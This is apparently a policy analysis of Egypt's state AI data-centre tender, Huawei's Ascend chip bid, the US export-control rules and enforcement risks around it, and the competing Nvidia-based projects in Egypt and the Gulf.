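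The Export-Import Bank can typically finance up to 85% of a contract, the same share that Chinese state banks were to provide for the business district in Egypt's new capital. If the interest rates were similar, an American loan could offset much of any financing advantage Huawei has. But a place on the Commerce Department's list only gets a consortium a priority referral. Each agency applies its own lending standards and could still refuse, for example because of Egypt's debts. The State Department would not tell Bloomberg whether any federal money was available for Egypt.

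### What an American package for Egypt would need

An American offer would need at least six things, and the US government fully controls only the export licence.

| Requirement | Who decides | What Washington can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lead company | The company itself | Introduce it to Egyptian officials and offer support |
| Operator | The consortium and Egypt | Make an American operator a condition of the licence |
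| Chips | Nvidia or AMD | Little, but the order would be easy to fill |
| Export licence | The Commerce Department | Approve it, speed it up, attach conditions or refuse |
| Finance | Egypt and the lender | Offer loans, guarantees or insurance |
| Customer contract | Egypt | Lobby for the American offer |

A recent deal with Qatar shows that the government can license chip exports on a large scale when it wants to. On 23 November, the government agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal includes rules on physical and remote access and on checking who the customers are.

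Egypt would need about 420 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to match Huawei's whole offer in theoretical 16-bit performance. That is 0.14% of Qatar's allowance, so the number of chips would be a poor reason for a long review.

Reviewers would probably care more about military and surveillance uses, and about who else could use the data centre. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries. That rule should have little effect on a data centre that served only Egyptian ministries.

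Finding a lead company could be harder than getting the licence. Epoch AI estimates that a late Blackwell chip costs $40,000, so 420 of them would cost about $17 million, a very small sale for Nvidia. Microsoft could earn more by running the data centre for years, but it might not want to be responsible for a system that the Egyptian police use to track people. Egypt's plans for five to seven much larger data centres could make the first contract more attractive if the winner had a good chance of getting the later ones.

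*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned that the government might use the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Egypt's tender looks like the opposite case, because American companies had shown little interest in the country and a loan or a promise of a quick licence might change what they did.

But Egypt would still choose the supplier and the timing, and a quick licence and a cheap loan would not help a consortium that missed the tender's undisclosed deadline.

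## What legal power does the United States have over Egypt's choice?

The United States can block sales of American AI chips to Egypt because the shipments need a US licence. It has much less power over a sale by Huawei. The Commerce Department says Ascend chips were probably made in breach of US export rules, so anyone who buys, finances or uses them may be breaking those rules too. That could worry a bank or contractor that depends on dollars or American goods, but the rules would be very hard to enforce against the Egyptian government.

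### Licences for American chips

The United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 and extended the licence requirement to many other countries a year later. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Egypt among them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it was worried about buyers in these countries passing chips on to China, so limiting Egypt's own computing was not the main aim.

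The rule uses country groups that the agency already applied to other goods. Group D:1 covers national security concerns, D:4 covers missile technology and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo. Exporting advanced AI chips to a country in any of these groups requires a licence, unless the country also belongs to one of two groups of closer partners. The requirement applies to Egypt because it is in D:4, which reflects an older concern about missiles.

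Egypt benefits from not being in D:5. Under the 2023 rule, reviewers presume that they will approve applications for D:4 countries and refuse those for D:5 countries such as China. They also presume refusal if the customer's headquarters or parent company is in a D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. Huawei's cloud region in Cairo would therefore have little chance of getting Nvidia chips, while an Egyptian ministry would start with a presumption of approval. The summary of the agency's latest chip rule, from November 2026, lists no change to these presumptions. But reviewers can still refuse the ministry, and they would have reasons to hesitate over a system for the military and the police.

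The 2023 rule uses two measures to decide which chips count as advanced. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If a chip can process numbers of different bit lengths, the highest result counts. Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip's dies in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, the stricter of two categories covers a chip that scores at least 4,800, or one that scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. The density test stops buyers from getting around the limit by using more, smaller chips.

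Nvidia's Rubin performs 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of at least 140,000, about 29 times the main threshold. Any Nvidia chip that could seriously compete with Huawei's offer would need a licence.

To get an export licence, the exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security what it wants to ship, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The bureau can approve the sale on conditions, such as the customer keeping the chips at a named site or letting the exporter inspect them. Breaking a condition is an export violation. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for chips bound for China and Macau, including customer screening and a cap on volume. A cap would be pointless for an order as small as Egypt's. The bureau would be more likely to restrict resale and remote access, and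 it might try to bar Huawei's engineers from the data centre.

The US licence requirement also covers transfers within a country, so an Egyptian ministry that wanted to hand its chips to another Egyptian body might need US permission again.

### The worldwide rule that never took hold

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The main compliance date for companies was 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

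The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which confused exporters. GAO added to the confusion in May 2026 by deciding that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the practical effect to be small, because GAO can't force the Commerce Department to enforce anything.

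Exporters to Egypt still needed licences during this period. For example, Nvidia's H200, an older chip than Blackwell, needed a licence for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 even though the worldwide requirement had been scrapped, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

The rule of 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule also restored the earlier requirements for the three D groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Egypt is therefore in roughly the same legal position as in 2023.

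In the five added countries, exporters that meet reporting requirements can ship chips to American companies without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes this exemption only for those five. Microsoft could apparently equip its own data centre in Brazil without a licence but would need one for the same chips in Egypt, even though the agency added Brazil because it considered the risk of diversion there unusually high.

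The November rule could also limit Egypt's plan to export computing. A data centre needs a licence to provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is at most about 86 Rubins, slightly more than one Nvidia rack holds. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies even if the owner takes on such customers only after the chips arrive. Chinese companies would be natural customers for data centres beside the cables between Asia and Europe, so Egypt could lose some business.

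### How using an Ascend chip could break US law

Nobody has asked the United States to license the Huawei chips, so it has no application to refuse. Its legal argument relies instead on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item subject to US export rules if they know of a violation connected with it. The rule works a bit like laws against handling stolen goods, under which someone can be guilty of buying the goods without having taken part in the theft.

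The agency applied this to Chinese AI chips on 13 May 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). Its reasoning has four steps:

1. Chinese companies probably design their AI chips with American software or technology, or have them made on equipment derived from it. Under what are called foreign direct product rules, this can bring a chip under US export rules even if it never enters the United States.
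2. The companies would then have needed US licences to send the design files to the factory and to get the finished chips back. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List could also have required a licence.
3. They probably had no licences, so they probably broke the rules.
4. Anyone who knows this and then buys, uses or services the chips risks breaking General Prohibition 10.

The fourth step depends on what counts as knowing, and Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, explains that awareness of a high probability is enough. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, thinks the guidance was meant to make buyers aware so that they could no longer plead ignorance. The agency had used the same method after Russia invaded Ukraine, when it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach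 of US rules. The list put anyone who serviced those aircraft at risk.

The Commerce Department soon removed the words "anywhere in the world" from its announcement, but this probably made little legal difference because the guidance is addressed to people and companies "in the United States and abroad". Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes it as a prohibition on both Americans and foreigners. According to the firm, none of the agency's usual exceptions for AI chips applies, and a user would need a separate waiver.

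The argument is weakest where it presumes a violation without evidence about any particular chip. The agency tells buyers to ask their supplier whether the necessary licences exist, and Huawei almost certainly couldn't produce them. But if a buyer challenged a penalty, the agency might have to show that a violation had occurred, and the records that would prove it are mostly in China. The argument also requires other countries to accept that the United States can regulate a sale between China and Egypt because of the tools in a Chinese factory, and many governments wouldn't accept that.

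### The chips in Huawei's bid

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. If Huawei supplied 910Bs for the 600 inference chips, the warning would cover them directly. For some of them, the case could be stronger than a presumption, because the violation would be much better documented for a 910B containing a die that TSMC made in breach of US controls.

The 1,408 training chips are from the 950 series, which Huawei had not yet announced when the agency wrote the guidance. This doesn't help Egypt much, because the agency calls its list of chips illustrative and applies the same presumption to any Chinese chip above the performance thresholds. A 950DT performs about 486 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 7,800, well above the 4,800 threshold.

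The argument about tools also applies to the 950DT. SMIC makes its dies, almost certainly with some American equipment, and Huawei is on the Entity List. The memory could be another problem because some of it may have been smuggled.

So all 2,008 chips probably carry the same kind of legal risk, and Egypt couldn't avoid it by insisting on the newer model. The agency said it would update the list as needed. Adding the 950 would make it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance, but the prohibition could apply even if the chip isn't listed.

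An exemption for testing affects what Egypt can do before it signs a contract. The agency won't act against someone who obtains a chip solely to find out its technical capabilities, so an Egyptian laboratory could probably measure the speed of a single 950DT. A pilot in which a ministry ran its own programs on a few servers would be harder to fit under the exemption, which covers the evaluation of "an individual IC", meaning one chip.

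The other is a related regulation, which Lichtenbaum mentions in a footnote, that also forbids negotiations to facilitate the prohibited activities. Read literally, it could cover a consultant or a bank helping to arrange the Huawei deal now, before any chip has left China. The agency is unlikely to punish anyone for talks that did not produce a deal.

The definition of servicing could have the biggest practical effect. Commerce officials have told industry groups that updating software on a computer with these chips counts as servicing them if the software supports the chip. They take the same view of exporting any part that someone else will build into a server with such a chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, since a company that sells a server part isn't obviously servicing the chip beside it. But American suppliers have little reason to challenge the officials' interpretation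 for a small Egyptian customer. Many will probably refuse to support the system, which would leave Egypt more dependent on Huawei.

### Penalties and who would face them

The agency threatens imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges in its guidance, but gives no amounts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum criminal penalty at 20 years in prison and $1 million for each violation. The agency can also impose a fine without a criminal trial, up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A $40 million chip purchase could in theory lead to a fine of $80 million.

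| Who | What might break the rule | What the United States could do | How much it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian ministry | Buying and using the chips | Put it on the Entity List or refuse it American chips | A lot, if it also wants Nvidia chips |
| Egyptian contractor | Installing or maintaining them | Fine it or cut it off from American goods | Severely, if it relies on American equipment |
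| Bank | Lending for the purchase or handling payments | Fine it | Severely, if it needs access to dollars |
| American supplier | Providing parts or software updates | Fine or prosecute it at home | Severely |
| Huawei and iFlytek | Selling and servicing the chips | Add to existing restrictions | Slightly, since both are already on the Entity List |

US export regulations apply to an Egyptian ministry on paper, because they count government agencies as "persons". But foreign states have broad immunity in American courts, and the United States is not going to seize servers from an Egyptian military site. The Commerce Department could put the ministry on the Entity List, as it did with police bodies in Xinjiang, but that would be an extraordinary step against a government whose armed forces receive American aid.

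Washington's control over American chips is a more realistic means of pressure. The Nvidia-based centre announced in September will need licences for its chips, and the Commerce Department could delay or refuse them without proving that Egypt had broken any rule. It could also grant them on condition that the project excludes Ascend chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened tougher measures, such as import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. That threat concerns American chips reaching Chinese users, not purchases from Huawei, but the agency could seek similar measures against a Huawei buyer to deter others.

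A contractor is easier to punish than a government. A telecoms company that installed the Ascend cluster might use American servers and software in its own network, and losing them could cost it far more than it earned from the contract. Huawei could reduce this risk by doing most of the work with its own staff, though local companies would probably still supply the building, power and cooling. It is unclear which of these companies the agency would pursue. Wiring the building is not servicing a chip in any ordinary sense, but officials have already interpreted "servicing" very broadly.

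Banks are at risk because General Prohibition 10 specifically covers financing. Most dollar payments between countries pass through banks in the United States, which gives American investigators records and a reason to claim jurisdiction. Egypt and Huawei could avoid this by paying in yuan through a Chinese state bank with little American business. The warning might therefore push Egypt towards Chinese finance without stopping the sale.

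The United States may never have penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip. Lichtenbaum, writing three months after the guidance, cited the Russian aircraft as a precedent but no case involving Chinese chips. Companies in China still install Ascend chips openly and in large numbers, so they don't seem very afraid of the guidance. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that no government had yet tested the guidance by publicly refusing to follow it. Egypt therefore can't learn from an earlier buyer how the United States would respond.

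### China's response

China's commerce ministry objected within days of the guidance. It called the American position unilateral bullying and said it undermined the trade truce the two countries had just reached in Geneva. It also warned that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, could be breaking Chinese law.

It cited the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets the injured company sue for damages in a Chinese court. The government can also freeze the assets of people involved in such measures, refuse them visas and bar them from doing business in China. Under separate rules from the same year, the commerce ministry can order companies in China not to comply with a foreign law it considers unjustified.

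An international bank with branches in New York and Shanghai might therefore break General Prohibition 10 if it financed the Huawei bid, but Huawei might sue it in China if it withdrew and gave the American guidance as its reason. The bank's lawyers would probably advise it to stay out of the bid from the start, or to find a commercial reason for withdrawing.

The Egyptian government is in a much easier position, because it hasn't signed a contract with Huawei. It can reject the bid on price, performance or delivery date without mentioning American law, and Huawei would have little to sue over. If Beijing wanted to punish Egypt, it would more likely hold back loans or investment than go to court.

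### Whether Washington warned Egypt

It is unclear whether American officials have raised the Ascend guidance with Cairo. The State Department's public statement on Egypt was about partnership and respect for other countries' sovereignty, which would be hard to reconcile with a threat of penalties. Officials might have warned Egypt privately, or held back because they thought an attractive American offer would work better. They might also have wanted to avoid another dispute with Beijing just before Xi's visit.

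A private warning could still matter more than the published guidance. Egypt's earlier decisions on 5G and Russian fighter jets suggest that it responds more to specific threats than to general advice. The guidance is closer to general advice, since it addresses the whole world and has no known record of enforcement against foreign buyers. If American officials told the ministry that Egypt would lose its licences for Nvidia chips for buying Ascend chips, Egyptian officials would have to take that threat much more seriously.

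## What has Egypt agreed to since the report?

The Egyptian government has signed cooperation documents with China and a letter of intent with the American company Cisco. The larger deals announced since August, including the $1 billion Cassava project, are between companies, and there is no public sign that anyone has started building. Egypt has not announced a decision on the tender Huawei bid on.

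| Date (2026) | Who | Customers | Chips | Capacity | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Egypt's communications ministry and China's planning agency | None named | None named | None named | None named | Signed cooperation document |
| 3 September | Heka Data, a US consortium and the communications ministry | Egyptian and regional | Not given | Not given | Not given | Talks, with studies still to do |
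| 8 September | Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric | Cloud and AI users | Not given | 20 MW, later 200 MW | $200 million, later $1 billion | Signed agreement |
| 8 September | Vodafone Business and Cassava Technologies | Companies and government bodies | Nvidia, number not given | Not given | Not given | Signed partnership |
| 24 September | Nvidia and the communications ministry | None named | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Memorandum in preparation |
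| 17 November | Aedan Looking Glass and Magnom Properties | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | $750 million | Partnership between developers |

### What Xi and Sisi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Cairo on 1 and 2 September for the 70th anniversary of diplomatic relations between Egypt and China. The Egyptian Presidency's *Egypt-China Joint Communiqué on the Further Deepening of their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026) has 21 points, only two of which mention AI. In the fifth, the presidents encourage companies to take part in "joint projects pertaining to renewable energy, Artificial Intelligence, digital transformation, and localized manufacturing". In the fourteenth, Egypt commends China's initiative to launch a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization but does not promise to join it.

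The communiqué covers data centres separately, in its sixth point, which promises "expanding collaboration in advanced technology" and lists cloud computing, data centres, semiconductors and cybersecurity. The usual press summary, that the presidents agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI, combines these points. The Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism translated in *Joint Statement* (2026), divides the subjects the same way. The communiqué doesn't mention Huawei, the tender or any purchase of chips.

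Financial News' *U.S.-China Showdown Over Egypt Data Center* (2026) suggested that the statement could strengthen Huawei's bid because it mentions data centres and semiconductors. But the statement also mentions shipbuilding, seawater desalination and wind turbine towers, so being on the list is weak evidence of support for the bid.

The passages on money could be more useful to Huawei. China and Egypt renewed and enlarged their currency swap, which lets each central bank borrow the other's currency. Their presidents also agreed to promote trade in local currencies. Egypt could then get yuan without buying dollars, which would make it easier to pay Huawei without involving American banks.

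Accounts differ on what the two governments signed. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that Xi and Sisi did not sign concrete agreements on AI and technology. But the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt* (2026) lists AI among the subjects of documents signed in front of the two presidents. Business Today Egypt's *Egypt & China sign 5 agreements to expand strategic cooperation* (2026) lists no AI document, but it does list one on "information technology" between Egypt's communications ministry and China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. This is probably the document that the Chinese foreign ministry described as covering AI.

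Neither account gives its terms. There is no public evidence of a contract to build or buy anything, so the newspaper is right if that is what "concrete" means.

The communications ministry also signed a letter of intent with the network equipment maker Cisco around the time of Xi's visit. According to Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt, Cisco sign AI cooperation agreement*, the letter covers training for Egyptians and the use of AI in government services. Letters of intent usually aren't binding.

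### The meeting with Heka Data

On 3 September, the day after Xi left, Communications Minister Raafat Hindi met Heka Data and a group of American data centre developers to discuss their proposed commercial hub. According to Business Today Egypt's *Egypt explores major data center, AI hub with US consortium* (2026), the developers outlined their vision for it and offered to work with the government on the necessary studies.

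The two sides discussed a preliminary size, but the published account doesn't specify megawatts, chips or a budget, or name the American companies. The heads of Egypt's telecoms regulator and its technology industry agency attended, as did representatives of the state-controlled operator Telecom Egypt. Their presence suggests that the government took the project seriously, though it was still only an idea.

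### Two agreements in the Cassava project

The partners in the Cassava project signed two agreements on 8 September, and international coverage followed on the 9th. Many reports described the two agreements as a single Nvidia data centre, which makes the project's figures hard to understand.

One agreement establishes Africa Data Centres Egypt, a venture between three companies to build and operate a large data centre. Vodafone Business, part of the British telecoms group, would bring customers and cloud services. Elsewedy Electric, an Egyptian company, would handle construction and power. Cassava Technologies, a London-based company that runs data centres in several African countries, would operate the site. The Egyptian government isn't a partner, though Hindi attended the signing.

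The other agreement is between Vodafone Business and Cassava only. In Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt's First National AI Factory*, the two companies describe a service that would rent out Nvidia chips, so Egyptian customers could train or run models without buying hardware. "AI factory" is the industry's name for a data centre devoted to training and running AI models.

Business Times' *Cassava Technologies partners Vodafone and Elsewedy Electric* describes the AI factory as part of the larger data centre project, while TelcoTitans' *Vodafone signs pair of data centre deals* reports it as a separate deal. Both could be right, because the AI factory could rent space in the new building.

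The announced figures of 20 MW, 200 MW and $1 billion are for the building venture. The partners want to attract large AI workloads, but they haven't said how much of the capacity would go to Nvidia chips. *Egypt's first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn*, from tech.africa, pointed out that the announcement also didn't give a site or the number of chips. Calling the whole project a $1 billion purchase of American AI technology is therefore misleading.

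### What $1 billion could pay for

The partners aim for 20 MW within three years and expect that phase to attract about $200 million in foreign direct investment. At the full 200 MW, total investment would reach $1 billion. These figures don't fit together neatly, since capacity would grow tenfold while the investment figure would grow only fivefold.

Some of the difference makes sense because the cost of a first phase often includes land, roads and a grid connection that later phases can share. But the $200 million covers only foreign investment, so it may leave out money from Elsewedy and Egyptian banks. If the first phase costs more than $200 million in total, even less of the $1 billion remains for the other 180 MW.

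No published budget separates the building from the chips. A rough assumption for the building, power supply and cooling alone is $10 million per megawatt, though the cost varies a lot between countries. According to Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout*, Cassava planned to spend $700 million on data centres with 15,000 Nvidia chips in five African countries, or about $47,000 per chip. At two kilowatts per chip, a megawatt can run 500 chips, so a data centre with chips included costs about $23 million per megawatt.

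| | First phase, 20 MW | Full target, 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Announced money | $200 million (foreign investment only) | $1 billion |
| Announced money per megawatt | $10 million | $5 million |
| Cost without chips, at $10 million per megawatt | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Cost full of Nvidia chips, at $23 million per megawatt | $470 million | $4.7 billion |

On these assumptions, $1 billion would pay for a data centre of about 43 MW with 21,000 Nvidia chips, or for 100 MW of data-centre buildings without chips. It wouldn't pay for 200 MW of either. The cost estimate with chips may be too low, because Cassava already owned some of the buildings in its African plan.

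The most likely explanation is that the partners' $1 billion figure mainly covers the building and its power supply, and that they expect many customers to install their own equipment, as is common in the industry. Even then, $1 billion would be unusually cheap for 200 MW, so the site could end up costing much more or being much smaller.

Cassava's earlier plan also gives a hint of how many Nvidia chips Egypt might get. After installing 3,000 in South Africa, the company planned to install a total of 12,000 across Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco over three to four years. An equal share for Egypt would be 3,000 chips, which would need about 6 MW. Even if these were old H100s, they would have about three times the theoretical computing power of Huawei's whole offer. The Cassava project could therefore provide more computing than the Huawei bid while being far smaller than the headlines suggest.

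### Progress since the signing

In early November, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026) found no public reports of construction milestones or customer contracts. That isn't alarming after two months, because a project of this size needs a site, permits and a grid connection before much building can start. Elsewedy's experience with substations and cables should help.

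Cassava's record in South Africa is a better reason for doubt. The company planned to install Nvidia equipment there by June 2025, according to a release published by Business Quest, but it began only in March 2026, as Williams notes. Sherif Shaltout, a manager at a Cassava subsidiary, told EnterpriseAM shortly before the South African launch that the site would have just over 2,000 chips, not the 3,000 planned earlier. A similar delay in Egypt would push the first 20 MW into 2030.

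The 200 MW target is also very ambitious for the region. Williams cites an industry association's estimate that Africa's active data centres have a combined capacity of 360 MW. The Egyptian site would increase that by more than half.

The Nvidia chips will need American export licences, which the partners' announcements don't mention. But Shaltout listed export controls, power and finance among the obstacles to building data centres in Africa.

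### The same customers as the tender?

The Cassava project and the tender would share some customers. Cassava says government bodies will be able to rent Nvidia computing through Vodafone Business, and Shaltout expected large institutions to provide most of the early demand in Egypt. A health ministry that needed chips for a few weeks to adapt an Arabic model could use the AI factory instead of waiting for a state data centre.

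But the tender is for the state's own systems, including military and surveillance ones, and Cassava's announcement mentions neither use. Egypt's armed forces might not want their data in a building that a foreign company operates and shares with commercial customers. The AI factory could set aside separate machines for them, but there is no report that anyone has asked for this.

If civilian ministries rented Nvidia chips while the security services bought from Huawei, the Cassava project would make the state system smaller or less urgent but wouldn't replace it.

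### The Nvidia memorandum and a $750 million project

The planned memorandum with Nvidia, which Whitehead reported on 24 September, would probably not commit anyone to buy or sell chips. Three days later, *"الاتصالات" وNVIDIA.. تعاون يتجاوز التدريب إلى بناء قدرات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (السيد, 2026) argued that Hindi's talks with Nvidia went beyond training courses, towards building computing capacity in Egypt. There is no public report that the two sides have signed the memorandum, and its effect on chip sales would depend on what they agreed afterwards.

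The $750 million data centre in the New Administrative Capital has two developers, the American firm Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed Magnom Properties, although XOL Africa's headline calls them "US firms". If the budget includes Nvidia chips at the price in Cassava's African plan, it would pay for about 16,000 of them, or 32 MW of capacity. If it covers only the building, it might pay for 75 MW. It isn't clear which the budget covers, or whether the developers have any customers yet.

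The location would be convenient for government customers, since many ministries have moved to the new capital. But that doesn't show that the project was proposed in response to the tender, and the two developers could be planning to rent most of the space to private companies.

### The claim that Washington won

Lee wrote in mid-September that "the big tech deal" had gone to Washington. The article appeared on Alhurra, an Arabic-language outlet that the US government funds, so it deserves extra checking. Its basic facts are mostly right. Egypt's largest announced AI project would use Nvidia chips, and Xi's visit produced no comparable Chinese project.

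Lee also points out that Chinese companies have signed dozens of technology agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, but the largest with a public value is a joint venture worth $206 million. The terms of many of these agreements are secret, so we can't tell how much larger the American deals are.

The conclusion about Egypt is much weaker. The Cassava project isn't the contract Huawei bid for, and Huawei could still win that one. British and Egyptian companies are building the Cassava project. Nvidia would sell them chips, but by the measure above, an order of 3,000 would cost at most about $140 million, a small part of the headline $1 billion.

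There is also no evidence that the State Department brought the partners together. The companies' statements don't mention the department, and Nvidia's role doesn't show that the department's efforts succeeded, because Nvidia and Cassava were already working together. Before mid-2025, more than a year before Bloomberg reported the Huawei bid, Cassava was already planning to put Nvidia chips in Egypt. TechMoran's *Cassava Technologies Deploys NVIDIA-powered AI Factory in South Africa* again listed Egypt among the countries where Cassava would expand next. Shaltout told EnterpriseAM that Cassava was considering a new building, an existing one or both in Egypt, and would announce concrete plans in 2026.

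So the Huawei bid didn't cause the Cassava project. It could have affected the timing of the ceremony or the attention it got, and Egyptian officials may have been glad to show Washington an American-supplied project a week after Xi's visit. That is speculation, because negotiations between three large companies normally take months.

The one real link to the US government is through its development finance agency, the DFC, which bought a stake in Cassava in December 2024 together with Google and the Finnish state investor Finnfund. They invested $90 million in total, according to Finnfund's *Cassava Technologies receives USD 90 million equity investment* (2024). The money was for Cassava's networks and data centres across Africa, not specifically for Egypt, but it probably made Cassava better able to take on a project like this. If American policy helped, it did so through this investment,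 which was made 20 months before the State Department began calling companies about Egypt.

Nvidia seems to be ahead in Egypt's commercial market, with the government contract still open. *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi's Egypt Visit* (Hamzawy, 2026) argues that Egypt wants strong ties with both the US and China without depending on either, and Egypt's dealings since August are consistent with that.

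### The state of the tender

On 8 September, the day of the Cassava signing, Thompson (2026) wrote that Egypt had not yet announced a decision on the tender. There has been no public report since of an award, a rejection of Huawei or a cancellation. Huawei's talks with Egypt's telecoms regulator in October show that the two were still on good terms, but the talks covered digital infrastructure in general, and the regulator may have no say in the tender.

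The silence probably means that Egypt hasn't decided. Egypt could have chosen a supplier in secret, since governments often hide military contracts, but Huawei would have good reason to publicize its first known export of Ascend chips, and people familiar with the bid have already talked to reporters once.

Egypt may not yet have decided how much computing the state needs. In September, Hindi said the government was still preparing a national data centre strategy that would set out the storage and computing needs of the state and the main economic sectors, according to w.media's *Egyptian data center venture targets US$ 1 billion investment* (2026). Officials might sensibly wait for that strategy before choosing between Huawei's 2,008 chips, an American system and rented capacity. Waiting would also give American companies time to prepare an offer, if the tender's rules still allow one.

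## Where else have Huawei and US suppliers competed for national AI projects?

Before it bid in Egypt, Huawei tried to sell Ascend chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but nobody has confirmed a sale in any of these countries. The two Gulf states signed up for American chips instead, in far larger numbers. Malaysia is the closest match for Egypt. Its government backed away from an Ascend project within a day in 2025, returned to the idea in 2026, and hasn't announced a choice.

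### Huawei's 2025 offers in the Gulf and Thailand

Huawei's timing in the Gulf was poor. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the region, his administration announced deals to send the UAE and Saudi Arabia at least tens of thousands of Nvidia and AMD chips, and probably more than a million, Free Malaysia Today reported. Huawei's approaches to potential customers became public two months later, in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025).

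Huawei was offering 910Bs in the low thousands. By the figures used earlier for Egypt, 3,000 of them would have matched at most about 520 of Nvidia's Blackwells in 16-bit calculations. The Jerusalem Post reported that potential buyers in the UAE showed no interest and that Huawei had no final deal anywhere. Thailand would have been a fairer test of demand because it wasn't part of the Gulf agreements. However, the state of its talks was unclear, and no result has become public since.

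Huawei also offered these customers remote access to a CloudMatrix 384, its system of 384 newer 910C chips. The machine would stay in China because Huawei didn't have enough 910Cs to export. Remote access is close to useless for a government that wants to keep its data at home, though it might suit a company that needs cheap computing for a few months.

### What the Gulf states have received

The chips in the American deals announced in May 2025 still needed export licences. The first big approval came six months later, when the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell GB300s to G42, the Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. It is unclear from the Middle East Institute's account whether the limit was 35,000 each or in total. Even 35,000 in total would have about 80 times the computing power of Huawei's whole offer to Egypt.

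It was still a modest start by Gulf standards. The institute estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would use about 70 MW. It also complained that there was no timetable for delivery after approval. The security and reporting conditions had not been published when it wrote, and there is no public count of the chips that have arrived.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the start of work on a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus led by G42 with American partners. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported in December 2026 that the first two buildings, with a combined capacity of 200 MW, were complete after about 19 months. They could hold around 100,000 chips, but a finished building can be mostly empty, so the report is good evidence of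 construction but only weak evidence of how much computing power is installed.

Other Gulf figures don't establish how many chips are in use. In CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), about a second Emirati company, "deploys" can mean anything from an order to a running cluster. Qatar's allowance of 300,000 chips is a maximum, and iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a software company's article compiling published figures, found no confirmed sale under it.

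The UAE has since received much easier terms. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved it out of Country Group D:4, the missile-related group that makes Egypt subject to chip licensing, and into A:5, a group of closer partners. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence, on the condition that they become US companies by 10 April 2027, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* gives the date as 6 April.

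Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, also qualify, but state-owned corporations and government contractors don't. So Washington doesn't automatically rule out military customers, which matters for Egypt because Huawei's bid names the military as a user.

But the Emirati company G42 had agreed to divest from Huawei before its partnership with Microsoft, and the UAE brought enormous amounts of money to its deals with American companies. Egypt can also agree to give up Huawei, with some harm to its relations with Beijing, but it can't offer that much money.

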